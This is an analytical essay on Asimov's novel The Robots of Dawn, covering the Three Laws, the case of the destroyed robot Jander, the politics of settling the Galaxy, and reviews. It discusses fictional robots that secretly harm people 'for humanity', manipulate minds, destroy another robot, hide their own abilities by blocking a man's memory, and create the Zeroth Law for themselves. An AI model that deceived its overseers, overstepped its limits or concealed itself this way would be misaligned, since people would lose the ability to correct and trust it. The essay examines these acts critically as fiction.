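# Asimov's The Robots of Dawn: the killing of a robot, Giskard's secret and the limits of the Three Laws

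## The Three Laws and the earlier Baley novels, 1940 to 1982

*The Robots of Dawn* (1983) is a science-fiction detective novel by the American writer Isaac Asimov, in which a policeman from Earth must find out who destroyed a robot's mind on the planet Aurora. People who discuss artificial intelligence still mention it because every robot in the book has a short list of built-in rules, the Three Laws of Robotics, and the plot depends on how much those rules leave undecided. Asimov had been writing about such robots for more than forty years, and the novel relies on many ideas he had worked out in earlier stories.

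### The laws and their ranking

Asimov began writing robot stories around the age of twenty because he was bored with a stock plot in which robots destroy their makers. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for computer professionals, quotes Asimov's later explanation that he wanted his robots to be "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". Engineers fit dangerous machines with safeguards, and the Three Laws serve that purpose in his robots.

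They took shape in a conversation in December 1940 between Asimov and John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*. Each man gave the other the credit. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, Asimov said that Campbell had formulated all three, while Campbell thought them already implicit in Asimov's first robot stories. The First Law appears alone in "Liar!" (May 1941), and the full set appears for the first time in "Runaround" (March 1942):

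1. A robot "may not injure a human being" or, "through inaction", let one come to harm.
2. A robot must do what people tell it to do, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot "must protect its own existence", provided that this conflicts with neither the First Law nor the Second.

The order of the laws matters as much as their wording. The First Law overrides the Second, so nobody can simply order a robot to commit a murder or help with one. A robot told to let someone dismantle it would seem to have to comply, because the Second Law overrides the Third. Clarke draws out this consequence, which Asimov later softened.

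Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947) is about robots built without the second half of the First Law. Ordinary robots keep rescuing people whose work exposes them to brief and fairly harmless radiation, so officials obtain robots that may not injure a human but need not prevent harm. Such a robot could let go of a heavy weight above someone's head without breaking the shortened law, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight. Once the weight was falling, gravity would be doing the harm, and the law would not require the robot to catch it.

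In the stories, the laws are part of the physical structure of the positronic brain, the fictional platinum-iridium device that serves Asimov's robots as a mind. He never explained how it works, but he needed it to make a robot unable to choose to break a law, as a person can. A robot still has to work out what counts as harm, who counts as human and whether a remark was an order. Asimov openly said this suited him as a writer, because the 61 words of the laws held "just enough ambiguity" to keep supplying plots. The laws also influenced engineers. Clarke reports that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with the subject to reading Asimov's collection *I, Robot* (1950) as a teenager. Engelberger was born in 1925, so the teenage part is doubtful.

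### Laws as competing potentials

In Asimov's robots, each law produces a potential, a push towards or away from an action, whose strength depends on the situation. The First Law normally pushes much harder than the Second, and the Second harder than the Third, but the higher law does not always win. A robot therefore does not simply check the laws in order and follow the first one that applies.

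In "Runaround", a conflict between the Second and Third Laws leaves a robot stuck. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, are running short of the selenium that keeps their life-support system going, and Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool. Speedy doesn't return. The men find it running in a huge circle around the pool and quoting Gilbert and Sullivan as if drunk. Powell eventually works out that something at the pool is dangerous to robots. Because Speedy was so expensive, its makers had given it a stronger Third Law than usual, while Donovan had given the order casually, with no hint that lives depended on it. Speedy is circling where the weak Second Law potential to obey equals the strong Third Law potential to protect itself.

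Asimov gives no figures for this, but a few invented ones make the mechanism plain. Suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant strength of 2, however far away it is. Suppose self-protection pushes it back with a strength of 8 divided by the square of the distance, so that the push grows steeply as the robot gets closer. At distance 4 the push is 8/16, or 0.5, which is less than 2, and the robot goes forward. At distance 1 the push is 8, and the robot retreats. The two balance where

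8 / d² = 2, so d² = 4 and d = 2.

The potentials balance at every point at distance 2 from the pool, and these points form a circle. Neither potential acts along the circle, so nothing stops the robot from running round it. If Donovan gives the order urgently, with a strength of 8, the balance moves to 8 / d² = 8, or d = 1. If the edge of the pool lies at distance 1, the robot can collect the selenium under the urgent order but never under the casual one, although the words and the ranking of the laws are the same.

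The same arithmetic applies to the engineers' rescue attempts. They put oxalic acid, which can destroy Speedy, in the robot's path, hoping that a stronger Third Law will drive it home. Speedy only changes its route and settles into a new balance, much as raising the 8 in the example to 18 would widen the circle from 2 to 3. Calling it back also fails, because a brain caught in the conflict cannot take in a new order. Powell finally risks his life by walking out into the lethal heat. This triggers the First Law, which is far stronger than the other two, and Speedy breaks off to save him.

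Clarke compares the deadlock to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally attractive bales of hay. He suggests that designers program robots to notice a deadlock and then either pick an option at random or take a small step in some direction and reconsider. In the worked example, only the random choice would help. The pull is stronger than the push outside the circle and weaker inside it, so a robot that takes a small step inward or outward ends up back on the circle.

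Still, weighing harms against each other has advantages. In Asimov's first robot story, later called "Robbie", a robot nursemaid snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Robbie accepts a small harm to prevent a large one. A robot that treated the First Law as an absolute prohibition might have done nothing, unable either to hurt her slightly or to leave her to die.

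By 1983 Asimov was explaining all this openly in his dialogue. Clarke quotes a speaker in *The Robots of Dawn* who warns against thinking of a robot's response as "a simple yes or no, up or down, in or out", because speed of response also matters. In the same novel, the Third Law is distinctly stronger relative to the Second away from Earth, so a robot there would question an order to destroy itself and want a very good reason before obeying. A contradiction can send a robot round in circles or, if severe enough, permanently shut down its mind, which the novel calls mental freeze-out.

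### "Liar!" and "The Evitable Conflict"

Two of the early stories are especially relevant to the later novel. In "Liar!" (1941), a manufacturing fault produces Herbie, a robot that can read minds. Herbie can see that the truth would hurt people, so it tells them what they want to hear. It falsely assures the robot psychologist Susan Calvin that a colleague is in love with her. When she finds out, she makes Herbie face the fact that both lying and telling the truth hurt people, and its mind collapses.

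The story broadens the meaning of "harm" in the First Law to include hurt feelings. A telepathic robot can detect this kind of harm, so it has a duty that an ordinary robot never notices, and a reason to deceive people to spare their feelings. Characters in *The Robots of Dawn* refer back to the episode.

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) moves from one person's feelings to the whole economy. Four computers, the Machines, manage production across the Earth, and they have begun to make small errors that damage people who oppose them. Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have extended the First Law from human beings to humanity, and they slightly harm a few people so that they can keep guiding everyone else.

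Asimov limited the harm a Machine can do. In a line that Clarke quotes, it cannot harm anyone "more than minimally, and that only to save a greater number". The Machines' opponents lose influence or position, but nobody dies. But the Machines keep their reasoning secret because people who knew of it would resist, and the official who hears Calvin's explanation is at first horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that humanity never had a say, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces it did not understand. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction treats the story as the forerunner of the Zeroth Law, the rule about humanity as a whole that Asimov put above the other three in 1985.

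### Earth, the Spacers and Elijah Baley

The detective novels take place about three thousand years from now. In *The Caves of Steel* (1954), Earth's eight billion people live in vast domed cities, and most are so used to enclosure that the open air terrifies them. They also dislike robots and tightly restrict them. The Spacers descend from people who left Earth long before to settle other planets. They have fifty rich, thinly populated worlds, where robots do most of the work. They live very long lives, have few children and look down on Earth.

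Elijah Baley is a plainclothes policeman in New York, with the usual fear of open spaces and prejudice against robots. When someone kills a Spacer envoy named Sarton just outside the city, Baley has to work with a Spacer partner, R. Daneel Olivaw, whose R stands for robot. Daneel is a humaniform robot, which looks just like a human, and Sarton built it in his own likeness. Baley has a low opinion of the laws at this stage. He rewords the First Law to let a robot hurt people whenever it can prove that the hurt is "for the human being's ultimate good after all", which comes close to what the Machines do in "The Evitable Conflict".

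During the case Baley meets Han Fastolfe, a roboticist from Aurora who believes that Spacer society has stagnated and that people from Earth should start settling new planets. Baley comes to agree, and the 1983 novel takes up the question of who gets to settle the Galaxy.

*The Naked Sun* (1957) sends Baley and Daneel to Solaria, a Spacer world with only 20,000 human inhabitants and an enormous number of robots. Solarians find it disgusting to be in the same room as another person and prefer to meet by hologram. Someone has beaten a scientist named Rikaine Delmarre to death, and the obvious suspect is his wife Gladia, who says she remembers nothing. The only witness is a household robot whose brain failed because a human was harmed in its presence. Baley solves the case, keeps Gladia's part in it to himself and grows attached to her. She leaves Solaria for Aurora, where he meets her again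 in the third novel.

In both novels, people get around the First Law by using robots that do not know they are helping to kill. In *The Caves of Steel* the murderer has a robot carry a gun across open country, where hardly anyone from Earth would dare to walk, and does not tell it what the gun is for. In *The Naked Sun* a roboticist gets a robot to detach its arm and hand it to Gladia during a furious quarrel with her husband, and she strikes him with it. The roboticist also tricks other robots into poisoning a man's drink. The law restrains a robot only from harm that the robot can foresee, so a person who divides a crime into innocent-looking tasks can have robots carry out most of it. Readers of these two books would have expected the third to have a human culprit and a robot that did not know what it was doing.

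### The return to the series

That third book took a long time to appear. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Asimov, Isaac* recounts that Asimov stopped writing fiction regularly in 1958 and turned to popular science. His exceptions included the prize-winning novel *The Gods Themselves* and a short Baley story, "Mirror Image", both from 1972. Readers who had been asking for more of Baley thanked him for the story but said they had meant a novel.

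His full return came in 1982 with *Foundation's Edge*, which continued his other famous series, the Foundation stories. They tell of the fall of a Galactic Empire and of psychohistory, an imagined mathematical science for predicting the behaviour of very large populations. The novel won a Hugo, the award that members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on, and ranked twelfth for its year on the University of Virginia's list of American fiction bestsellers.

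Asimov then began to join the two series into a single history of the future. The Empire had no robots, so he had to explain what had happened to them if they had once been everywhere. Over several books, he eventually explained that robots had brought about the Empire and kept out of sight. Gunn (2023), in *The Robots of Dawn by Isaac Asimov*, regards the 1983 novel as the first stage of this work and points to its early hints of psychohistory.

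Doubleday published *The Robots of Dawn* on 21 October 1983. Kirkus Reviews welcomed Baley back after 26 years but found the detection talky and sometimes implausible, and missed the "fire and inventiveness" of the two books from the fifties. The novel still sold well, ranking twelfth on the University of Virginia's bestseller list for 1983, as *Foundation's Edge* had the year before. The Hugo Awards' *1984 Hugo Awards* lists it among the five finalists for best novel, which David Brin's *Startide Rising* won. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 1984* places it second to Brin's book in the poll run by the magazine *Locus*.

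*The Robots of Dawn* (419 pages in its first edition) is about as long as *The Caves of Steel* (224) and *The Naked Sun* (187) combined. Gunn overstates its length in calling it more than twice as long as the two put together.

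## The destruction of Jander and the dispute over settling the Galaxy, 1983

Two years after the Solaria case, Baley is forty-five and spends one afternoon a week outside the city walls with a group of mostly younger people who are learning to bear the open air because they hope to settle other planets. No ship may leave Earth without the Spacers' consent. Baley has asked three times to argue the matter on Aurora, the largest and strongest of the Spacer worlds, but his superiors have ignored him. Aurora then asks for him after Jander Panell, a humaniform robot like Daneel, suffers a mental freeze-out and suspicion falls on Jander's builder, Han Fastolfe.

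Fastolfe has made things worse for himself by saying that only he has the skill to have destroyed Jander, while denying that he did it. His only alternative explanation is a random fault, which he admits is extremely improbable. Gunn calls the novel a locked-room mystery, and the locked room in this case is Jander's brain.

### Murder, property and Gladia's loss

Lavinia Demachek, an official from Earth's justice department, briefs Baley in the opening chapters. When he asks whether Fastolfe is accused of murder, she replies that it is not quite murder, and Baley briefly thinks someone has killed Daneel. He calls the offence roboticide, the deliberate destruction of a robot's mind. Penguin Random House still advertises the book as a "bizarre case of roboticide".

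Jander belonged to Fastolfe, who had lent him to Gladia, so under Auroran law his destruction is at most a matter for a civil court. It is probably not even that, since nobody is likely to punish a man for ruining his own property. Baley had assumed that Spacers would let in a detective from Earth only for a murder, but he learns that they want the case cleared up for political reasons.

Gunn writes that the novel spends some time on why destroying a robot is murder. Baley is inconsistent about it. On the afternoon the summons arrives, a messenger robot called R. Geronimo annoys him, and he briefly considers jamming its brain with a contradictory order. He refrains because the repair might cost him a year's pay. Soon afterwards he shouts at Demachek because he thinks Daneel is dead. He seems to care about Daneel as a friend who looks and behaves like a man, and seems to have no general view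 about robots.

Gladia has lost a lover whom she secretly thought of as her husband. Aurorans are relaxed about sex and would not be surprised that she had used a robot for it. But they understand marriage as a union that could produce children, so a robot husband makes no sense to them, and she can't expect anyone to treat her as a widow. As in "Liar!", the First Law in this novel covers hurt feelings. Clarke quotes a passage in which a robot would "do injury" by rejecting a friendly gesture. By that standard, whoever stopped Jander's mind also injured Gladia.

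Fastolfe's estranged daughter Vasilia, a roboticist at the rival Robotics Institute, tells Baley that her father would do anything to advance psychohistory and was capable of destroying Jander just to observe Gladia's reaction. Fastolfe admits to having had ruthless impulses in the name of science but says he has never acted on them. Baley has little evidence beyond what the two of them tell him.

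### How a robot's mind stops

R. Geronimo's visit also shows how a freeze-out begins. Headquarters has sent the robot to fetch Baley on his afternoon off, and Baley orders it to go back without him. The robot can't obey both orders. Both come from human beings, so the Second Law applies to each, and the potentials they create are about equally strong. The robot walks a few steps away, turns round, tries to come back and then stands still, shaking all over. Clarke quotes the novel's technical term for this, "an equipotential of contradiction on the second level", which ordinary people shorten to "roblock".

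The order from headquarters is slightly stronger than Baley's, so Geronimo eventually starts to deliver the rest of its message, sounding slightly drunk. If Baley repeated his order more forcefully, he could complete the block and damage the robot's brain. He withdraws it instead, and the robot's voice clears at once because nothing now opposes headquarters' order.

A more advanced robot can break such ties. If two courses of action would cause exactly the same amount of misery, it picks one "in a completely unpredictable way" and then follows it without question. Following it without question also matters, because a robot that chose at random but kept reconsidering could go on turning back and forth as Geronimo did. Two clumsy orders that would paralyse Geronimo should therefore leave Jander unharmed.

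Even so, no robot is completely safe. According to another line that Clarke quotes, there is "always some way of setting up a contradiction", however subtle the brain, and Asimov presents this as a truth of mathematics. To take an invented example, suppose someone persuades a robot that choosing at random would itself do as much harm as either of the two courses. The robot must now decide whether to use its tie-breaking rule before it can use it, and that decision may also be tied. To set such a trap, a person would need to know how this particular brain measures harm and what it does when it gets stuck.

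This is why Jander's freeze-out looks like the work of an expert. His brain could handle the ordinary contradictions that come up all the time. A fatal one must exist, but it would be so rare and intricate that he would be very unlikely to run into it by accident, while somebody who understood the design could construct it on purpose. Fastolfe's claim to be the only such person is believable, because the Robotics Institute has had many scientists working on humaniform robots and has failed to build one.

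The argument still has a gap. It shows that the culprit needed Fastolfe's knowledge, but this implicates Fastolfe only if nobody else could have got that knowledge from him. The robot Giskard had got it from him, and Baley uncovers Giskard's part in the affair at the very end.

### How robots weigh harm, truth and orders

The simplest way to destroy an obedient robot would be to order it to destroy itself. On Aurora, where the Third Law is stronger, such an order would probably fail unless the person giving it could point to something like "a clear and present danger". A careless or spiteful remark would not have been enough to destroy Jander.

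The First Law does not specify whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. In the novel, harm through action generally outweighs harm through inaction, "all things being reasonably equal". Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot gives the harm it causes one and a half times the weight of the harm it allows. If pushing someone out of the way would do that person a harm of 4, the robot counts it as 6. It would push to save somebody else from a harm of 7, but not from a harm of 5, even though pushing would reduce the total harm in both cases.

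The extra weight on action moves the tie from 4 to exactly 6, so the robot still needs a way to break ties. Any other fixed weight would move the tie too, without removing it, which fits the claim that nobody can design a brain immune to every contradiction.

Another rule is that a robot should choose truth over untruth if the harm is roughly equal either way. Baley questions robots throughout the case, and he can use this rule to judge how far to trust them. They may deceive him if the truth would hurt someone noticeably more than a lie. The character who explains these preferences adds that they hold only "in general".

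When two potentials are nearly equal, a robot also responds more slowly, and an observant person can see it hesitate. Baley notices Geronimo's hands trembling and realises that the robot has two conflicting orders. Clarke adds that a robot may have to decide how much force to use, for example when holding somebody back.

According to Clarke, the force of each law also depends on the robot's programming, experience and earlier instructions, so two robots could react differently to the same words. Clarke thinks that a person would need considerable education, concentration and composure to take all this into account, and might prefer to leave the judgement to a suitably equipped robot. Because robots differ in this way, the culprit needed specific knowledge of Jander's brain, beyond a general knowledge of the Three Laws, to stop Jander.

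### Humanists and Globalists

Most Aurorans care less about Jander than about what the scandal will do to Fastolfe. Earth's people have long been confined to their own solar system. In Asimov's "Mother Earth" (1949), the colonies forbid them to leave it after winning a three-week war. Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, compares this to an iron curtain and reads the later novels as a cold war between two blocs that could turn hot. The comparison makes sense of Demachek's caution, since Earth supports Fastolfe only in private for fear that open support would ruin him. But the two sides are badly matched, because Earth cannot send out a ship without permission. The decisive quarrel in this novel is also between two groups of Aurorans rather than between the two blocs.

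The parties' names can mislead a modern reader. *Auroran Globalist Party*, an entry in Fandom's fan-written encyclopedia, identifies them as the Humanists, to whom Fastolfe belongs, and the Globalists, one of whose leaders is Kelden Amadiro, the head of the Robotics Institute. The Globalists put one globe, Aurora, ahead of all the others. Most members of the Institute support them, and one of Fastolfe's daughters, Lumen, is running for office on their ticket. Demachek calls the Globalist side the extremists and Fastolfe a moderate, which is also how Fastolfe describes himself.

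The Humanists believe that all humans have a right to explore the Galaxy. Fastolfe also wants Aurora to rely less on robots, let new generations come forward sooner and make an alliance with Earth.

Amadiro agrees with Fastolfe that Spacers are badly suited to the hardships of a new planet, even one that ordinary robots have already tamed. He wants to send humaniform robots ahead to live there and turn it into another Aurora. Kirkus Reviews describes the likely result as a succession of dull, culturally stagnant planets. The plan depends on a design that only Fastolfe has, and he refuses to share it. Spacer scientists live so long that they prefer to work alone and keep their results to themselves, and Amadiro founded the Institute partly to overcome that habit.

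Baley finds a problem in the plan when he interviews Amadiro. To prepare a world that suits people perfectly, the robots would have to share people's needs and way of life, and even age and reproduce. Baley asks how a planet of such robots would differ from a planet of human beings, and how soon the robots would decide that they were the real humans. Amadiro replies that he would still prefer a galaxy of Auroran robots to one full of people from Earth. Clarke quotes a roboticist in the novel who says that a sufficiently human robot "would be accepted as a human". If the robots accepted one another as human, the First Law would require them to protect each other, and they might no longer put biological humans first.

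Jander's destruction therefore matters politically because it removes one of the only two humaniform robots in existence and damages Fastolfe, the man who could build more. Demachek warns that if Fastolfe's opponents can force an election within a few weeks, they will take complete control of the government. She has to think of everyone on Earth, while Fastolfe, she points out, is risking only his own position. If Baley makes a mistake on Aurora, he will also strengthen the anti-Earth feeling that already weakens Fastolfe.

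Rutilan Horder, the Chairman of the legislature, makes the final decision. Formally, he has hardly any power and votes only to break a tie. But after a dispute that nearly led to civil war, Aurorans began to settle their disagreements before voting, so the vote itself produces an overwhelming majority. The Chairman judges which side should give way, and almost everyone follows him as long as he seems competent and fair. Baley needs to convince only Horder, and he does not have to meet a criminal court's standard of proof.

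### Baley's case against Amadiro

Baley gathers his evidence from a series of interviews and a journey that goes badly. He questions Gladia, Vasilia and then Santirix Gremionis, a designer of clothes and hairstyles who breached Auroran manners by continuing to offer himself to both women after they had refused him. During the conversation, Gremionis realises that Vasilia had steered him towards Gladia. He is so offended that he reports Baley for slander.

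On the way back from the interview with Amadiro, Baley's hovercraft breaks down in a thunderstorm because someone has sabotaged its air compressor. He suspects that Amadiro wants to capture Daneel and orders both his robots to run. When a group of robots arrives and questions him, he tells them that he has sent Daneel back to the Institute, and they leave. He then stumbles out into the storm and collapses from his old fear of open spaces. Gladia and the robots find him and bring him to her house.

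The next day Baley, Fastolfe and Amadiro meet the Chairman. Baley argues that Amadiro could learn Fastolfe's methods without Fastolfe's help by questioning a humaniform robot thoroughly enough to work out its design. With Baley helpless in the storm, the Institute would have had a respectable excuse to take Daneel in and examine him unsupervised. Baley's account is consistent, but it would not prevail if a prominent Auroran denied it.

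Baley then asks how Amadiro knew that Jander was Gladia's husband, a word Amadiro had used in their earlier conversation. No Auroran would have guessed this, and Gladia had not discussed the relationship with outsiders. Amadiro replies that he may have heard it from somebody. Baley insists that only Jander could have told him.

Daneel lived with Fastolfe, an expert who would have noticed any interference, while Jander lived with Gladia, who was much less likely to notice. Amadiro suggested to Vasilia that she turn Gremionis's attention to Gladia. Gladia liked walking, so Gremionis took her on walks of several hours. While they were out, Amadiro questioned Jander by trimensional viewing, a kind of holographic call. Jander's frankness also fits the rules described above. A human had asked him a question, robots prefer the truth when the harms are equal, and he may not have seen how his answer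 could hurt Gladia.

Baley adds that these sessions might have caused the freeze-out. Amadiro loses his temper and protests that his experiments were completely harmless, admitting in front of the Chairman that he carried them out. The Chairman now sides with Fastolfe. Amadiro can't win an open fight after a full investigation, so he accepts that Earth's people may share in settling the Galaxy. In return, Fastolfe gives him the data on building humaniform robots he had always refused to release.

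Amadiro's slip and his outburst together make it nearly certain that he had been talking to Jander in secret. The sabotage makes it plausible that he wanted Daneel next, although nobody proves who ordered it. None of this shows that he caused the freeze-out. He had good reason to keep Jander working, since he could not question a dead robot, and in the outburst that exposed his experiments, he also denied that they had done any damage.

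Still, Baley's suggestion makes an accident easier to believe. The improbable fault Fastolfe proposed had to occur during ordinary household life, whereas an examiner deliberately asks a robot one strange question after another. If each question had a one-in-a-million chance of setting up a fatal contradiction (the figures are invented), ten thousand questions would raise the total risk to about one in a hundred. That chance is small, but it is enough to make Amadiro fear an inquiry and to give the Chairman someone other than Fastolfe to suspect.

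The Chairman needs nothing more, because he has already said that Jander's case is secondary to the dispute over settlement. Stoskopf (2019), in *The Robots of Dawn and Robots and Empire by Isaac Asimov*, separates the outcome of the colonisation question, which is all that interests the Aurorans, from that of the crime, which Baley solves in secret. Fastolfe escapes ruin even though no one has publicly shown who destroyed Jander.

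### The reviewers' verdicts

Kirkus Reviews complained that the novel has "no real villains or life-and-death issues", and that Baley makes wild accusations in a tiresome effort to gather information. The accusations are certainly wild, and two of them nearly end his investigation. The complaint about the stakes is less fair, since billions of people may remain confined to one planet if Fastolfe loses. But those people are far away, and the reader mostly sees Baley sitting in comfortable rooms and asking questions.

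The British critic David Langford was kinder in *White Dwarf* in May 1984. He called it "a cerebral book" and admired its pacing and plotting, although he noted that the most exciting physical event is Baley getting caught in the rain. He was much harsher about the pacing in a second review, for *Starburst* in July 1985 (in *Short Langford Reviews*), where he complained of padding, dull writing and Three Laws "repeated so often that they seem like thirty". He still considered the central puzzle "quite legitimate, fair and clever", but thought a 1950s editor would have told Asimov to cut at least a hundred pages.

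Other reviewers agree about the length. Michael Grossberg, writing in July 1984, thought the book should have been 300 pages, or even 200. Brian Clegg (2024), in *The Robots of Dawn (SF)*, finds the conversations "interminable", though he accepts that a detective story needs more talk than most novels. Readers do need the discussion of ties and random choices, though, to see why Jander's freeze-out is so unlikely to have been an accident, and why Fastolfe's boast about his own skill puts him in so much danger.

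## Giskard's secret and the road to the Zeroth Law, 1983 to 1986

Shortly before he leaves Aurora, Baley privately confronts R. Giskard Reventlov, the robot that has accompanied him and Daneel throughout the case. Giskard is an older model with a plain metal body, and people tend to overlook him. He admits that he stopped Jander's mind. In the two earlier novels, human culprits had used unwitting robots, but Giskard knew what he was doing and the people around him did not.

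### A robot that reads minds

Giskard can perceive and adjust what is happening in the minds of humans and robots. Fastolfe built him and made him nursemaid to his daughter Vasilia. As a child studying robotics, she practised on Giskard's programming, and one of her changes gave him this power without her noticing. Giskard refuses to tell Baley how it was possible. A commenter on the website Fantasy Literature points out that Asimov died without giving a satisfying explanation.

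Giskard used his power to take the necessary knowledge from Fastolfe's mind, then used that knowledge to cause Jander's freeze-out. Fastolfe was therefore right that no other human had the skill, and he was telling the truth when he denied causing the freeze-out.

The sequel, *Robots and Empire*, describes a narrower power. Kirkus Reviews (1985) calls it the power "to read and adjust emotions", and Giskard explains in the book that he perceives emotions easily and thoughts much less easily. A robot that mostly perceives emotions should have trouble copying a technical method from a roboticist's mind, so the two novels are hard to reconcile on this point.

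Giskard lets Baley remember the truth but puts a block in his mind that prevents him from ever revealing it, even by accident. On Aurora, suspicion stays with Amadiro, although he was apparently right to protest that his experiments had not harmed Jander.

### Stopping Amadiro or shielding Fastolfe

Accounts of the novel disagree about why Giskard did it. Fandom's entry on the novel says he wanted to stop Amadiro from learning how to build humaniform robots and to bring Baley to Aurora. Gunn writes that he acted to shield the robot's creator. Stoskopf adds that Giskard had his own secret mission, to judge whether to help Earth's people settle other planets. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, Giskard also nudged Gladia, Fastolfe and the Chairman into allowing Baley to take the case. If so, Giskard had already adjusted the Chairman's mind once before the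 Chairman settled the political dispute.

The plot best supports the first motive, stopping Amadiro. Amadiro was questioning Jander in secret, and Jander's destruction ended the questioning. Daneel, the only other humaniform robot, lived under Fastolfe's supervision. If Giskard meant to protect Fastolfe himself, he failed badly, because the act made Fastolfe the only plausible suspect and nearly ruined him. Gunn's reading works better if Giskard was protecting Fastolfe's secret design, but that motive is almost the same as stopping Amadiro.

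Fastolfe gives Amadiro the design anyway at the end of the case, and Giskard lets him. Giskard probably cared about the robots only as long as Amadiro could use them to shut Earth out of the Galaxy, though this is an interpretation. Once the Chairman had decided that Earth could take part in settling it, the design was much less dangerous. This reading also fits Giskard's interest in Baley. Giskard has come to believe that Earth's people must do the settling because they, at least, can see the walls of their prison.

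### Giskard's act and the First Law

The First Law protects human beings, and Jander was not human, so Giskard did not break it simply by stopping his mind. But Clarke notes that in other Asimov stories two advanced robots come to recognise each other as human for the purposes of the laws, and by that standard stopping Jander's mind would count as killing a human being.

The act also hurt people who were certainly human. Gladia lost the robot she thought of as her husband, and in this novel hurt feelings count as harm. Fastolfe faced disgrace. Baley crossed space in terror, collapsed in a storm and went home with a block in his mind. Giskard could hardly have been unaware of this harm, since he perceives distress more directly than any other robot.

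Giskard had to weigh this against the harm that Amadiro's plan would do to billions of people by keeping them on Earth. That harm was in the future, uncertain, and possibly small for each person. Giskard would also have been allowing it, not causing it, and robots normally give less weight to harm they merely allow. Clarke finds Asimov's stories inconsistent on how a robot should compare a likely small harm to one person with an unlikely but more serious harm to another. In one story he quotes, robots cannot quickly judge people's talent or usefulness, "so we go by numbers".

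If Giskard goes by numbers, the few people he hurts barely count. To use invented figures, suppose he does a total harm of 100 to Gladia, Fastolfe and Baley, and counts it as 150 because he causes it himself. Suppose that staying shut in does each of Earth's eight billion people a harm of only one thousandth. That adds up to 8 million. The act is then justified if it raises the chance of Earth's people getting out by more than

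150 / 8,000,000, or about 1 in 53,000.

Almost any reason for hope would be enough to justify the act, but by the same arithmetic a small mistake could do enormous harm. The scandal over Jander could have brought down Fastolfe and handed the government to his opponents, as Demachek feared, and Giskard would then have done the harm he was trying to prevent. The case for the act depends on whether it made Earth's escape slightly more or less likely, and nobody in the novel can measure that.

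Giskard did not adjust Amadiro's mind to make him lose interest in Jander, perhaps because he thought it safer to destroy a robot's mind than to change a man's. The First Law would favour that choice. Clarke observes that the psychological dangers of manipulating minds limit what a robot with Giskard's powers can do.

The block in Baley's mind needs a separate justification. The Third Law gives Giskard a reason to keep his secret, since people who knew it might well dismantle him, but it ranks too low to excuse tampering with a human being. Clarke suggests that the higher laws could excuse it, because learning of a mind-reading robot would alarm people, and the robot could spare them that harm by making them forget. The problem with this argument is that it gets stronger the more people would object, so a robot that everyone would find intolerable would have the best reason to stay hidden.

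According to Fandom's *R. Giskard Reventlov*, Giskard used his powers within the Laws of Robotics, even when he used them to keep the powers themselves secret. This claim holds only if the First Law lets a robot weigh a vague future harm to many people against a definite harm to a few. It also requires people to trust the robot's estimate, because the one human who knows enough to question it cannot speak about it.

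### Is the solution fair to the reader?

A traditional detective story gives readers the facts they need to solve the puzzle. *The Robots of Dawn* spends hundreds of pages on who could have known enough to stop Jander, and most readers will assume that nobody can learn what a person knows unless that person shares it. The objection is that readers never had a chance to solve the puzzle if Asimov can introduce a mind-reader, who breaks that assumption, in the last chapter.

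In a July 1984 review for the Libertarian Futurist Society, Michael Grossberg praised the novel's "daring 'deus ex machina' ending" and called the solution ingenious. The Latin phrase refers to the god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage by crane to resolve the plot. Critics normally use it for this fault, an ending that the story has not prepared the reader for.

Fans of the earlier books have also been disappointed. *The Mansion* (2016), a post on a blog about detective fiction, praises the first two novels because their puzzles depend on clearly stated laws. It considers the third the weakest mystery because the crime reduces the investigation to a search for somebody skilled enough to cause a mental block. A review on the blog *Dreaming About Other Worlds* (2011) also describes this crime as probably the weakest of the three.

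Asimov plants clues that Giskard can read minds. When Baley panics on the spaceship to Aurora, Daneel is in the room with him, yet it is Giskard who comes in from outside to help. Fastolfe retells the story of the mind-reading robot in "Liar!", so the reader knows that such a machine has existed. Giskard repeatedly acts as though he knows what other people are thinking, which is how Baley finds him out. TV Tropes accordingly classes the book as a fair-play mystery.

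These clues are enough for a careful reader to identify the culprit. If Fastolfe alone had the knowledge, and he is innocent, someone must have taken it from him, and Giskard is the only character who shows signs of being able to. The motive is harder to guess, because the reader does not learn until the meeting with the Chairman that Amadiro had been questioning Jander.

### *Robots and Empire* and the new law

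*Robots and Empire* (1985) is set about two centuries later. Baley is long dead, and people from Earth, now called Settlers, are colonising the Galaxy while the Spacers decline. Fastolfe has left Daneel and Giskard to Gladia in his will. At first only Daneel knows about Giskard's powers, and the two robots spend much of the book discussing the limits of their laws.

The Three Laws seem incomplete to Daneel and Giskard. A robot that has to protect the person in front of it, even when this endangers everyone else, could stand by while the human race died out. Clarke quotes a robot in this position, which senses "the oncoming of catastrophe" but "can only follow the Laws".

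A visit to Solaria further weakens their faith in the laws. The Solarians have abandoned their planet and left their robots behind. Gizmodo's *How Isaac Asimov's Non-Deadly Robots Got Lethal* recounts that an overseer robot there kills the people who approach it until Gladia slips back into her old Solarian accent and orders it to stop. The Solarians had programmed their robots to count only people who spoke with that accent as human, so the overseer can kill anyone else without breaking the First Law as it understands it.

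Daneel and Giskard conclude that the laws depend on the definitions a robot's designers choose. They decide that all members of *Homo sapiens* are human. Daneel then begins to wonder whether robots might modify the laws if people can, but the thought brings him so close to a roblock that he breaks off mid-word.

Daneel finds a way forward in something Baley told him two centuries earlier. On his deathbed, Baley asked Daneel not to let one death distress him too much, because an individual life is only "one thread in the tapestry". Daneel concludes from this that humanity as a whole matters more than a single human being. He states the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the First and forbids a robot to injure humanity or to let it come to harm "through inaction". The other three laws now apply only where they do not conflict with the Zeroth, so a robot may injure a person if humanity's safety requires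 it.

No human gives the robots this law. Inaba (2023), in *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, stresses that it comes out of a conversation between two robots, who must also decide for themselves how to apply it.

### "Vague groups and probabilities"

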